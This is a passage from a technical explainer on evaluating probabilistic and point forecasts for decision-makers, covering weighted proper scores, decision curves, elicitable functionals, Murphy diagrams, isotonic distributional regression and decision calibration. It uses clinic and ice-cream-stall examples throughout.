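The new score reverses the choice between the two tests, so the company would now build in V. A healthy patient whose forecast is 0.2 or more adds 0.125 to the total score. With U, this applies to all the healthy patients, who are 60% of all patients, so the average score is $0.6\times0.125=0.075$. V clears a sixth of the healthy patients, which leaves 50% of all patients, so its average score is $0.5\times0.125=0.0625$.

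However, the score gives the same penalty to forecasts of 0.25 and 0.9, because it puts no weight on the thresholds between them. Buja and colleagues show that a score is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Zero weight also causes trouble in training. The slope of the penalty is $(p-y)\,\pi(p)$, so training corrects each forecast in proportion to its error times its weight. If the model initially gives a healthy patient a risk of 0.9, where the weight is zero, that patient's outcome does nothing to correct the forecast.

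Buja and colleagues use smooth weights from the Beta family,

$$\pi(c)\propto c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1},$$

which are positive everywhere between 0 and 1. The log score has $\alpha=\beta=0$ and the Brier score has $\alpha=\beta=1$. If both numbers are positive, the average threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and larger numbers concentrate the weight around it. For the clinics, $\alpha=8$ and $\beta=60$ would give an average of about 0.12 and put roughly 95% of the weight between 0.05 and 0.2.

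### What tailoring does to a fitted model

Buja and colleagues first tested this on 4,000 simulated cases from an artificial problem by Hand and Vinciotti. As in the two-feature example in *Omnipredictors*, the boundary for each threshold is a straight line, but the lines are not parallel. Ordinary logistic regression, which uses the log score, gave a boundary for $c=0.3$ that ran roughly parallel to the true boundary for $c=0.5$. Fitting the same linear model with weights concentrated around 0.3 gave a boundary close to the true one for $c=0.3$.

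They then used medical records of 724 Pima women, some of whom had diabetes. They split the records at random 400 times into a training set and a test set. They fitted logistic regression on half of the splits and a tailored model, with weights centred on 0.9, on the other half. The tailored model had significantly lower losses for users with a threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.9 the improvement was of borderline significance, and at 0.5 the tailored model was slightly worse. All the splits came from the same 724 people, so the test gives little evidence about whether the result would hold for other patients.

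Both experiments used linear models, where Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help most. A flexible model can fit the boundaries for many thresholds at once, so it gains less from tailoring. If the model is accurate, they think the log score makes the best use of limited data.

Tailoring can also make fitting harder. In logistic regression the log score is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Scores in the Beta family are convex there only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both between −1 and 0, which rules out the Brier score and every weighting with a peak in the middle. Buja and colleagues argue that the fit can still be fairly stable if the model's forecasts are closer to the target threshold than the true probabilities are. They suggest shrinking the model's coefficients, except for the intercept, to encourage this.

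### Decision curves

Medical researchers use the same idea to evaluate models. In decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, they plot a model's net benefit for a range of thresholds. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula as

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ is the number of sick patients treated and $FP$ is the number of healthy patients treated. The factor $c/(1-c)$ converts unnecessary treatments into the same unit as correct ones. At a threshold of 5%, the example in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, each unnecessary treatment cancels one nineteenth of a correct one.

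Net benefit is a threshold user's loss in another form. If a share $\rho$ of patients are sick and the user's average loss is $L_c$, then substituting $\rho-TP/n$ for the share of missed cases gives

$$\text{net benefit}=\rho-\frac{L_c}{1-c}.$$

So at any given threshold, the model with the higher net benefit is also the one with the lower loss. Analysts compare each model with treating everyone and with treating nobody, since a model that does no better than both has no practical use. The two tests give these values:

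| Strategy | Net benefit at $c=0.1$ | Net benefit at $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model with U | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Model with V | 0.344 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.333 | −0.200 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

The curve shows each user's result separately, so nobody has to choose weights. But when two models' curves cross, as they do here at 0.25, they don't determine which model to sell to everyone. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which evaluates screening for opioid misuse, also reports the area under the curve over a range of thresholds. Using the area means weighting users again. Because net benefit divides the loss by $1-c$, the area gives a user at 0.5 nearly twice the weight of a user at 0.05. The choice of range matters even more. V has the larger area between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2, but U has the larger area between 0.05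 and 0.5, the range that paper uses for its curves.

### Do weighted scores pick the models that pay off?

Schneider and colleagues ask which evaluation scores rank models as users would. They call a score decision-aligned with a family of users if there is a weighting $\pi$ of those users for which, given any fixed outcomes, the score is a strictly increasing function of the users' weighted average loss. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the score ranks every pair of forecast sets as the weighted average loss does, including ties.

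For threshold users, the Brier score, the log score and accuracy all pass with the weights derived above, but expected calibration error does not. It sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. Suppose a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds one sick patient and one healthy one, so the observed frequency is 0.5. If the healthy patient's forecast is 0.5, raising the sick patient's from 0.5 to 0.55 makes the measure worse. If the healthy patient's forecast is 0.45, the same change makes it better. A user who decides about each patient separately has no reason to value the change differently in the two cases.

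Schneider and colleagues call the weights of all three aligned scores "pathological" because accuracy uses only one threshold, the log score puts unbounded weight on the extremes, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The objection to the Brier score is the weakest, since equal weights are reasonable for developers who know nothing about their users. Schneider and colleagues propose scores with explicit weights instead. For threshold users they use a Beta weighting with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=10$, which peaks at 0.1 and has 90% of its weight between about 0.03 and 0.36.

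They tested these scores on ten classification models and ten regression models, with five datasets for each task. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well a score's ranking of the models agreed with the users' ranking. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. For threshold users, the median $\tau$ of the weighted score was between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the dataset, which was 0.07 to 0.15 higher than for the log score. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a $\tau$ that is 0.1 higher means the rankings agree on about two more pairs. The test favoured the weighted score because the users' thresholds came from the same Beta distribution as its weights.

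The differences were larger for users who could accept a fixed loss instead of relying on an uncertain numerical forecast. On a wine-quality dataset, the log score had a median $\tau$ of −0.48 with these users' ranking, compared with 0.66 for the weighted score designed for them. But when users wanted to find the few cases most likely to be positive, even the score designed for them had a $\tau$ of only 0.09 on one dataset and −0.11 on another.

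A study of wind power is a harder test because the payoffs came from market prices instead of the assumed weights. A Belgian wind farm sells its electricity a day ahead and risks a penalty if it produces more or less than it promised, so not bidding can be better when the forecast is uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained the ten regression models on data from June to November 2024, then calculated what the farm would have earned with each in December. They resampled December's days 100 times to see how much the results varied.

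| Score | Median $\tau$ with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Weighted score for abstaining | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Weighted score for selecting top cases | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

A $\tau$ of 0.16 means that the score and the payoff agreed on 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Schneider and colleagues describe the weighted scores' agreement as stable and positive, but every interval in the table includes zero. One month of data from one wind farm is a reason to doubt that a good log score leads to good bids, but it is not strong evidence for the weighted scores. In two other studies using real financial data, the weighted score for threshold users agreed best with the profits from approving credit, and the weighted score for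 selecting top cases came second in choosing loans to fund.

None of this tests training on these scores. Schneider and colleagues built their scores to compare finished models and advise against training on them, partly because some have no usable slope and others cannot be split into separate penalties for each case. The score for threshold users has neither problem, since it belongs to the family that Buja and colleagues used for training. Still, training on it might not produce a better model, even if it ranks finished models well.

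### If the guess is wrong

Developers may guess the weights badly. Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of this by moving the peak of the users' thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 while leaving their score unchanged. Agreement barely changed at 0.2 and fell slightly at 0.5 and 0.9, where the score was still among the best. The score also did well in the credit study, although the thresholds in one of the two datasets were far from the assumed ones. These results are about ranking models that developers had already trained in other ways. A model trained on the wrong weights could do worse, because training might not correct the errors that matter to its actual users.

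Tailoring the score is riskiest for users whose thresholds fall outside the assumed range. If the company tailors its score to thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 and therefore builds in V, a surgical hospital that later buys the model gets no benefit from V. Adding one twentieth of the Brier score to the tailored score is a simple precaution. It gives every threshold a weight of at least 0.1, which makes the combined score strictly proper, and the combined score still favours V.

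Adding the Brier score also limits the damage from a wrong guess. No user can do better on average than with the true probabilities, so every threshold adds a non-negative amount to a model's excess score, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. If users' thresholds turn out to be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1 everywhere, their average excess loss is at most $1/0.1=10$ times the model's excess training score. Without the added Brier score, this limit would not exist. An individual user could still lose much more than the average, which is why some researchers try to protect the worst-off user instead.

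Schneider and colleagues warn that developers could choose explicit weights to make a favourite model win, and they recommend publishing the weights and reporting results for several alternatives. Defenders of tailoring can reply that developers could do the same by choosing between the Brier and log scores, and that readers can at least argue with weights they can see. The same kind of average over thresholds can also be used as a reward when training language models.

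A single curve of weights is enough only for yes-or-no events. The threshold users' scores can generate every proper score when there are two possible outcomes, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more, no family of simple scores described by a fixed number of parameters can do so. A company that predicts several skin diseases therefore has to guess what kinds of decisions its customers make, as well as their thresholds. Schneider and colleagues treat each disease as a separate yes-or-no decision, which doesn't cover a clinic that must choose one treatment for a patient who might have any of several diseases.

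## Name the quantity to be forecast

Developers who don't want to guess their users' stakes can choose which summary of the possible outcomes their model will report, and tell users which one it is. This matters most when the model forecasts a numerical outcome, such as next week's sales, with a single number. A forecast of 54 could be the mean of the possible sales, their median or something else. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that anyone who requests such a forecast must either disclose the scoring function in advance or name the functional they want. A functional is a summary of a probability distribution, such as its mean, median or 90% quantile.

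Suppose an ice-cream stall sells nothing when it rains, and the probability of rain is 0.4. On a dry day it sells between 80 and 100 tubs, with every amount equally likely. Dry days average 90 tubs, so the mean is $0.6\times90=54$. Sales have an even chance of exceeding the median, so the probability below it is 0.5. Rain contributes 0.4 of that, and the remaining 0.1 is a sixth of the probability of a dry day, so the median lies a sixth of the way from 80 to 100, at about 83. Gopalan and colleagues use the same distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, in *Omnipredictors*, but they print the mean as 0.45 instead of 0.54.

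You can't work out either number from the other. If sales on the best dry days doubled, the mean would rise and the median would stay at 83. If sales were instead spread evenly between 44 and 64, the mean would stay at 54 and the median would fall to 54. Which forecast looks better depends on the score. The mean has the lower expected squared error (1,964 against 2,824), while the median has the lower expected absolute error (37.7 against 43.2).

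Gneiting shows how badly an unsuitable score can mislead. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process and forecast the true mean every day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast. When the statistician switched to forecasting the median, which was only 0.455 times the mean, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

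In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the outcome. This score favors forecasts that are far too low. Suppose a shop will sell 10 units with probability 0.9 and 1 unit with probability 0.1. The expected percentage error is $0.1\times900\%=90\%$ for a forecast of 10 and $0.9\times90\%=81\%$ for a forecast of 1.

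According to Taggart (2022), *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a single daily maximum temperature without saying whether it should be the mean, the median or something else. To compare the forecasters with an automated system, a team had to find a score that suited the general public. Anecdotal evidence suggested that people forgive errors of 1°C and dislike errors of 4°C or 5°C, but consider 9°C hardly worse than 8°C. The team chose the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. This choice meant that forecasters should report a compromise between the mean and the median. The team did not consider scores that penalize forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low, so the choice does little for a grower who fears only frost.

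### Consistent scores and elicitable functionals

Let $S(x,y)$ be the penalty for forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$. This scoring function is consistent for a functional, such as the mean or median, if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the functional's true value, whatever the true distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. A functional is elicitable if a strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. Consistency is the counterpart of properness for single-number forecasts. Scoring a forecast distribution by its mean or median, with a scoring function consistent for that functional, gives a proper scoring rule.

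Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the scores consistent for the mean are exactly the Bregman functions. Each comes from a convex curve $\phi$, and the penalty is the height of the curve at $y$ above its tangent at $x$:

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\big[\phi(x)+\phi'(x)(y-x)\big].$$

If the true mean is $\mu$, forecasting $x$ instead of $\mu$ raises the expected score by

$$\phi(\mu)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(\mu-x),$$

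which is never negative, because a convex curve never falls below its tangents. Choosing $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives the squared error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Bregman functions are the familiar proper scores.

The $\alpha$-quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\alpha$, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. The scores consistent for it are the generalised piecewise linear functions,

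$$S(x,y)=(\mathbb{1}[x\ge y]-\alpha)\,(g(x)-g(y)),$$

where $g$ never decreases. With $g(t)=t$, this is the pinball loss, which charges $\alpha$ for each unit by which the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which it is too high.

A stock-keeper's costs lead directly to a quantile. Suppose the stall's owner has to order ice cream before knowing the weather. Each unsold tub costs $o$ and each missed sale costs $u$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that sales are at most $x$. After ordering $x$ tubs, the owner can order one more, which will go unsold with probability $F(x)$ and otherwise prevent a missed sale. The extra tub is worth ordering as long as

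$$u\,(1-F(x))>o\,F(x),$$

so the best order is the quantile at $\alpha=u/(u+o)$. If both errors cost the same, the owner should order the median, 83 tubs. If a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold tub, the 90% quantile is best, at about 97. If an unsold tub costs twice as much as a missed sale, $\alpha$ is $1/3$, and the owner should order nothing. No stock-keeper has a reason to order the mean.

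### Variance and expected shortfall

Some useful functionals, such as the variance and expected shortfall, are not elicitable. The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. Expected shortfall is a measure of financial risk that averages the losses in, for example, the worst 10% of cases. Both fail a test for elicitability due to Osband, and *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short proof of that test.

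Suppose a forecast of $t$ minimises the expected score under each of two distributions, and a coin toss decides which applies. Any forecast's expected score is then the average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so $t$ minimises that average too. An elicitable functional that equals $t$ for both distributions must therefore equal $t$ for their mixture.

The variance of sales is zero if sales are certain to be 0, and also if they are certain to be 100. If a coin toss decides between these two cases, the variance is 2,500. For expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, suppose one portfolio is certain to lose €5 million, and another loses €10 million with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of €5 million. If a coin toss decides between the portfolios, the loss is €10 million with probability 2.5%, €5 million with probability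 50%, and otherwise zero. The expected shortfall is then $(2.5\times10+7.5\times5)/10=6.25$ million euros.

Gneiting concluded in 2010 that it was unclear how anyone could compare forecasts of expected shortfall. A solution is to request a second number with it. As *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out, the variance and expected shortfall are both the lowest expected score that a forecast of another functional can achieve. The variance is the expected squared error of the mean. For expected shortfall in the worst 10% of cases, let $y$ be the loss and take

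$$L(x,y)=x+10\max(y-x,0),$$

which is a version of the pinball loss. Its expected value is lowest when $x$ is the 90% quantile, and this lowest value is the expected shortfall.

A forecaster can then report both a quantile $x$ and an expected shortfall $e$, and receive the penalty

$$\log e+\frac{L(x,y)}{e}.$$

For any positive $e$, the expected penalty is lowest when $x$ is the true quantile. At that $x$, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to $e$ is zero exactly when $e$ is the true expected shortfall. This version requires the expected shortfall to be positive. Replacing $L$ with the squared error gives a joint score for the mean and variance, which is equivalent to the log score for a normal distribution.

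In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved that the quantile and expected shortfall are jointly elicitable under mild conditions. Two other researchers had conjectured that such joint scores were generally impossible. The mean and variance were an easier case because they can be calculated from the means of $y$ and $y^2$, which are both elicitable, and vice versa. A joint score evaluates the two forecasts only as a pair, so a bank with a more accurate expected shortfall forecast can still score worse than another bank because its quantile forecast is worse.

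### Consistent scores can disagree

Naming an elicitable functional rules out many unsuitable scores, but infinitely many usually remain. Like proper scores, they can rank two incorrect forecasts differently.

Suppose one model forecasts mean sales of 40 tubs for the stall and another forecasts 70, when the true mean is 54. The first model has the lower expected squared error because its forecast is off by 14 instead of 16. Another Bregman score, which econometricians call QLIKE, is equivalent to $\log x+y/x$ for forecast $x$ and outcome $y$. Its expected value is $\log40+54/40\approx5.04$ for the first model and $\log70+54/70\approx5.02$ for the second, so the second model is better under this score.

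*Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (Yen and Yen, 2018) summarises the economist Patton's result that consistent scores may rank two forecasts differently unless both come from correctly specified models and one model uses all of the other's information. These conditions often fail in practice, and errors in estimating a model's parameters can also change the ranking.

This disagreement has a limit. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, explain that, for a single-number functional and under weak conditions, every strictly consistent score ranks the nearer of two forecasts on the same side of the truth higher. These scores would therefore all rank forecasts of 40 and 50 the same way. But over many days, each model may be closer on some days, and the scores can then weight those days differently.

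For some functionals, every consistent loss ranks forecasts the same way. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) gives an example for forecasts of proportions that add up to one, such as the market shares of three brands. The functional is a kind of average that minimises the expected squared distance to the outcome, measured along a curved surface. Under standard regularity conditions, it has only one consistent loss, apart from changes that do not affect rankings. This result is little help to users who need the ordinary mean.

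### Elementary scores and Murphy diagrams

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain the disagreements by breaking each consistent score into simple decisions. Suppose the stall's owner can rent a pitch for a fee equal to the profit on $\theta$ tubs. The owner rents it if the forecast $x$ exceeds $\theta$. Compared with someone who knew the sales in advance, the owner loses

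$$S_\theta(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y-\theta| & \text{if }\theta\text{ lies between }x\text{ and }y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ehm and colleagues prove that every score consistent for the mean is a weighted sum of these elementary scores. This extends Schervish's representation beyond yes-or-no events. If $\phi$ is smooth, the weight at $\theta$ is $\phi''(\theta)$. For quantiles, the elementary scores are the losses from bets at fixed odds on whether the outcome will exceed $\theta$.

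The forecast of 40 harms owners whose fee is between 40 and 54, because they turn down a pitch that would make money on average. The forecast of 70 harms owners whose fee is between 54 and 70, because they rent a pitch that loses money on average. Squared error gives all these fees the same weight. QLIKE weights a fee $\theta$ by $1/\theta^2$, so a fee of 40 counts about three times as much as a fee of 70. The missed opportunities at low fees therefore outweigh the losses at higher fees, and QLIKE ranks the forecast of 70 above the forecast of 40.

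Patton concludes from his result that anyone requesting forecasts should specify the exact loss function, not just ask for the mean. Ehm and colleagues agree that this is best when forecasters are paid by their scores. But weather centres serve many communities at once, and users' costs may be unknown or confidential. For these cases, Ehm and colleagues propose plotting a forecast's average elementary score against $\theta$ in a Murphy diagram, named after a meteorologist who drew similar plots in the 1970s. For yes-or-no events, the diagram shows the average loss of threshold users at each threshold, much as decision curves and plots of relative economic value do.

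If one forecast's curve is never above another's, the first forecast dominates the second: it does at least as well on every consistent score. For a finite set of past forecasts, it is enough to compare the curves at the forecast and outcome values.

The curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of annual inflation from two American surveys, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers, over 129 quarters. The professionals did better at low values of $\theta$ and the consumers at high ones, probably because the consumers came closer during the high inflation before 1992. The 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero everywhere, so the data do not establish that either group was better for any user. In another comparison, over 186 quarters, the professionals' probabilities of a recession in the current quarter had lower average losses than a simple statistical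 model's at every threshold, but the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

Those bands apply to one value of $\theta$ at a time. Yen and Yen therefore developed a test of whether a benchmark does at least as well as a competitor at all values of $\theta$ simultaneously. Using it, they found only weak evidence that popular predictors of American stock returns beat the historical average under any consistent score. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the plots to joint forecasts of a quantile and expected shortfall.

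### When one model is better for everyone

Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, give an exact condition for dominance between two calibrated forecasts of the mean. Here, calibrated means that outcomes average $x$ among the cases with forecast $x$. The last term of the Bregman score then averages to zero in each such group, and the expected score of a forecast $X$ for an outcome $Y$ is

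$$\mathbb{E}\,\phi(Y)-\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X).$$

The first term is the same for both models, so model A dominates model B exactly when $\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X_A)\ge\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X_B)$ for every convex $\phi$, which roughly means that A's forecasts are more spread out.

This condition explains why the two laboratory tests suited different hospitals. Test U gives risks of 0.2 and 0.6, and test V gives 0 and about 0.444. V does not dominate U because U's forecasts have the larger variance. U does not dominate V either, because only V gives a forecast below 0.2, so the convex function $\max(0.2-p,0)$ averages 0.02 for V and zero for U. A model that uses both tests dominates either test alone.

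A model can dominate another without having all of the other's information. Suppose sales vary because of four independent influences whose effects add up and have the same distribution. A calibrated model that observes the first two influences dominates a calibrated model that observes only the third, because its forecasts are more spread out. More spread is better only when the forecasts are calibrated. Adding random noise to a perfect forecast of the mean also spreads it out, but makes it worse.

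### Fitting a distribution for many scores at once

Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between scores. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, estimate the full distribution of an outcome, assuming only that higher values of an input never make high outcomes less likely. For the ice-cream stall, this could mean that a higher forecast temperature never lowers the probability of selling more than any given number of tubs.

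Suppose the stall sold 30, 60 and 50 tubs on days with forecast highs of 15°C, 20°C and 25°C. To estimate the probability of selling at most 55 tubs, the method first assigns 1 to each day with sales of 55 or fewer and 0 to the other day, which gives 1, 0, 1. The method does not let a hotter day have a higher probability of low sales, so it replaces the last two values with their average, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.5. Repeating this for every level of sales gives a forecast of 30 tubs with certainty at 15°C, and an equal chance of 50 or 60 tubs at both 20°C and 25°C.

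Henzi and colleagues prove that, of all forecasts that respect the ordering, this fit alone has the lowest average CRPS on the training data. It is also optimal for any weighted sum of threshold users' losses, over all levels of the outcome, and for any weighted sum of elementary quantile scores. Fitting the median, the 90% quantile or the probability of selling more than 85 tubs separately, under the same assumption, could not give a better training score. These results do not cover the log score, because it requires forecasts with a smooth density.

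In the earlier examples, users with different thresholds had to compromise because they shared one linear model with a single set of coefficients. Here, a user who acts on high sales needs only a cut-off temperature. The best cut-off never falls as the user's threshold rises, so a single rising curve can contain every user's best one.

This guarantee applies to the training data, and the forecasts can still be poor if the assumption is false, as it would be if the input were diameter and the disease were most common in very small and very large lesions. With several inputs, developers also have to decide how to order the cases. For a single ordered input, *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) proves a bound on the expected error, measured by CRPS, that shrinks at a rate of $n^{-2/3}$ with $n$ cases, so eight times as much data reduces the bound to a quarter. In a test on rainfall,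 Henzi and colleagues found that their method, which needed no tuning, was competitive with three established techniques designed for such forecasts.

### Which users a single number serves

Different users of the same sales forecast need different numbers:

| Decision | Summary needed | Value for the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rent a pitch for a fixed fee | Mean | 54 tubs |
| The same, with 50% tax on profits and no tax relief on losses | One-third expectile | 39 tubs |
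| How much to order, if both errors cost the same | Median | 83 tubs |
| How much to order, if a missed sale costs nine times as much | 90% quantile | 97 tubs |
| Whether to bet on selling more than 85 tubs | Probability of more than 85 | 0.45 |

The expectile in the second row is an asymmetric version of the mean. Ehm and colleagues show that it is the right cut-off for an investor who pays more tax on profits than they save on losses. In this example, half of any profit goes in tax, so the fee has to be much lower before the risk of rain is worth taking.

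The mean is enough for users whose loss from each action changes in a straight line with the outcome, because it determines their expected losses. Every loss from a yes-or-no event meets this condition, since a straight line can pass through any two points. A single probability can therefore serve every user of a disease forecast, whatever their losses. Sales can take many values, so a shopkeeper's loss may not follow a straight line, and no single sales forecast can serve every shopkeeper.

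A forecast of one specified quantile serves all stock-keepers with the same ratio of understocking to overstocking costs, whatever the size of their business. If there are a few known ratios, developers can publish a quantile for each, trained with its own pinball loss. If the ratios are unknown, users need the full distribution. Researchers studying omnipredictors for real-valued outcomes are looking for sets of summaries that are smaller than the full distribution but would still serve a family of losses.

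A user who knows which quantile to order may still need more than that number. Suppose an unsold tub and a missed sale each cost the owner €1, and the supplier charges a fixed delivery fee. The expected loss is €37.70 plus the fee if the owner orders the median, and €54 if the owner orders nothing. The owner should therefore order only if delivery costs less than €16.30, a threshold that can't be calculated from the median alone.

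## Calibrate the forecast to the decisions it will inform

Forecasts always contain errors, so users need to know whether they can take the probabilities at face value. For a yes-or-no event, calibration is enough, because the loss a user expects then matches the actual loss on average for each forecast value. With several possible outcomes, the same guarantee requires full calibration. For example, among all patients who receive the same list of disease probabilities, each disease must occur exactly as often as predicted. Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, decision calibration, which covers only the errors that could affect a stated set of users.

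### A clinic that trusts the wrong forecast

Suppose a company's model forecasts whether a lesion is a harmless mole or one of two cancers, carcinoma or melanoma. The model sorts 400 patients into four groups of 100.

| Group | Forecast (mole, carcinoma, melanoma) | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 80, 20, 0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 60, 0, 40 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60, 20, 20 |
| D | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 40, 40, 20 |

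A clinic has a cream that cures carcinomas. Leaving a carcinoma untreated has a loss of 1, and using the cream on a melanoma has a loss of 1.5 because it delays surgery. All other outcomes have a loss of 0. The clinic should use the cream when the probability of carcinoma is more than 1.5 times that of melanoma. According to the forecasts, this is true only in group C.

The clinic expects to leave 50 carcinomas untreated in the other groups and to use the cream on 10 melanomas, for a loss of 65. In fact, it leaves 60 carcinomas untreated and uses the cream on 20 melanomas, for a loss of 90. If it had never used the cream, its loss would have been 80.

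### Two promises to users

Let $p(x)$ be the forecast, $y$ the actual outcome and $\hat y$ an imaginary outcome drawn at random from the forecast. Let $\delta$ be a decision rule, which turns forecasts into actions. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for a set of users if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\delta(p(x)),\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\delta(p(x)),y)$$

for every loss $\ell$ in the set and every rule $\delta$ that is the best response of some user in the set. Users can calculate the left side from the forecasts alone. The right side is the loss they suffer.

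The company can then make each of these users two promises. First, they will know their average loss in advance, which is valuable to a hospital that learns the true diagnosis late or never. Second, no other user's decision rule would give them a lower average loss than their own. Decision calibration ensures that a user's expected loss equals their actual loss, both under their own rule and under any other user's rule. Because users choose their best response, their expected loss is no higher under their own rule than under another user's. The same is therefore true of their actual loss, so their regret against other users' rules is never positive.

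The clinic with the cream gets neither benefit. It expected to lose 65 but lost 90. It would also have lost less by following the rule of a clinic that assigns a loss of 4 to delaying melanoma surgery, since that clinic would never use the cream.

### What weaker forms of calibration cover

The company could have tested its model in two popular ways without noticing a problem. One is confidence calibration, which checks only the most likely class. Among cases where the model gives that class a probability of 0.6, it must be correct 60% of the time. The model would pass this test because the most likely class in the table is always a mole, and the number of moles is right in every group.

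Classwise calibration checks each class separately. Among the 200 patients with a carcinoma forecast of 0.1, 20 have a carcinoma, and among the 200 with a forecast of 0.3, 60 do. The melanoma forecasts also match the observed rates. The errors appear only when both cancers are checked together.

Zhao and colleagues prove that each test is equivalent to decision calibration for a narrow set of users. Confidence calibration covers users who either name a class and lose 1 if they are wrong, or say "I don't know" and lose a fixed smaller amount. Classwise calibration covers users who answer yes, no or "I don't know" about a single class, with separate losses for a wrong yes and a wrong no. The clinic must weigh one cancer against the other, so it belongs to neither set. Full calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for every possible loss, with any number of actions.

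### Why limiting the number of actions helps

Full calibration becomes infeasible as the number of classes grows, because there are too many possible forecasts to check. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it has 11 possible forecasts for two classes, 66 for three and 8,008 for seven. In a dataset of ordinary size, no patient would receive most of those 8,008 forecasts. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) cites a proof that the number of samples needed to test full calibration without further assumptions grows exponentially with the number of classes.

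A user with few actions doesn't need so many separate checks. With three classes, every forecast is a point in a triangle. The expected loss of each action is a weighted sum of the three probabilities, so a user with two actions divides the triangle along a straight line. A user with $K$ actions divides it into at most $K$ regions with straight boundaries. The user takes the same action throughout a region, so their average expected loss there depends only on the average forecast. If the average forecast matches the actual class frequencies in every region, the user calculates their average loss correctly.

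For a given rule $\delta$, the largest possible gap between expected and actual loss, relative to the size of the loss function, is

$$\sum_{a=1}^{K}\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p(x))\,\mathbb{1}[\delta(p(x))=a]\big]\Big\|,$$

where $y$ is now a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. There are infinitely many ways to draw the boundaries, but straight cuts are a simple enough family that one sample can estimate the gap for all of them at once. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to keep every gap below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially with $K$, the number of classes and $1/\varepsilon$.

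The tolerance is essential because, without it, a model with finitely many forecasts would have to be fully calibrated to meet the requirement for all two-action users. A straight line can separate any forecast at a corner of the set of forecasts from the rest, which means that forecast must be exactly right. The same argument then applies to the corners of the remaining set, and so on until no forecasts are left. With a tolerance, small errors scattered over thousands of forecasts can pass because they nearly cancel within each region.

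A user can also turn decision-calibrated forecasts into fully calibrated ones for their own purposes by replacing every forecast in a region with the region's average. This leaves at most $K$ different forecasts and does not change any of the user's actions. Other users would need different averages, so the company publishes the detailed forecasts.

### The recalibration algorithm

Zhao and colleagues start from a finished model and correct its forecasts using a separate set of cases with known outcomes:

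1. Search all the ways to divide the forecasts into $K$ regions with straight boundaries, and pick the one with the largest total gap.
2. If that gap is within the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the average difference between outcomes and forecasts in each region, and add it to every forecast in the region. If this produces an invalid probability, move the forecast back into the valid range.
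4. Repeat from the first step with the new forecasts.

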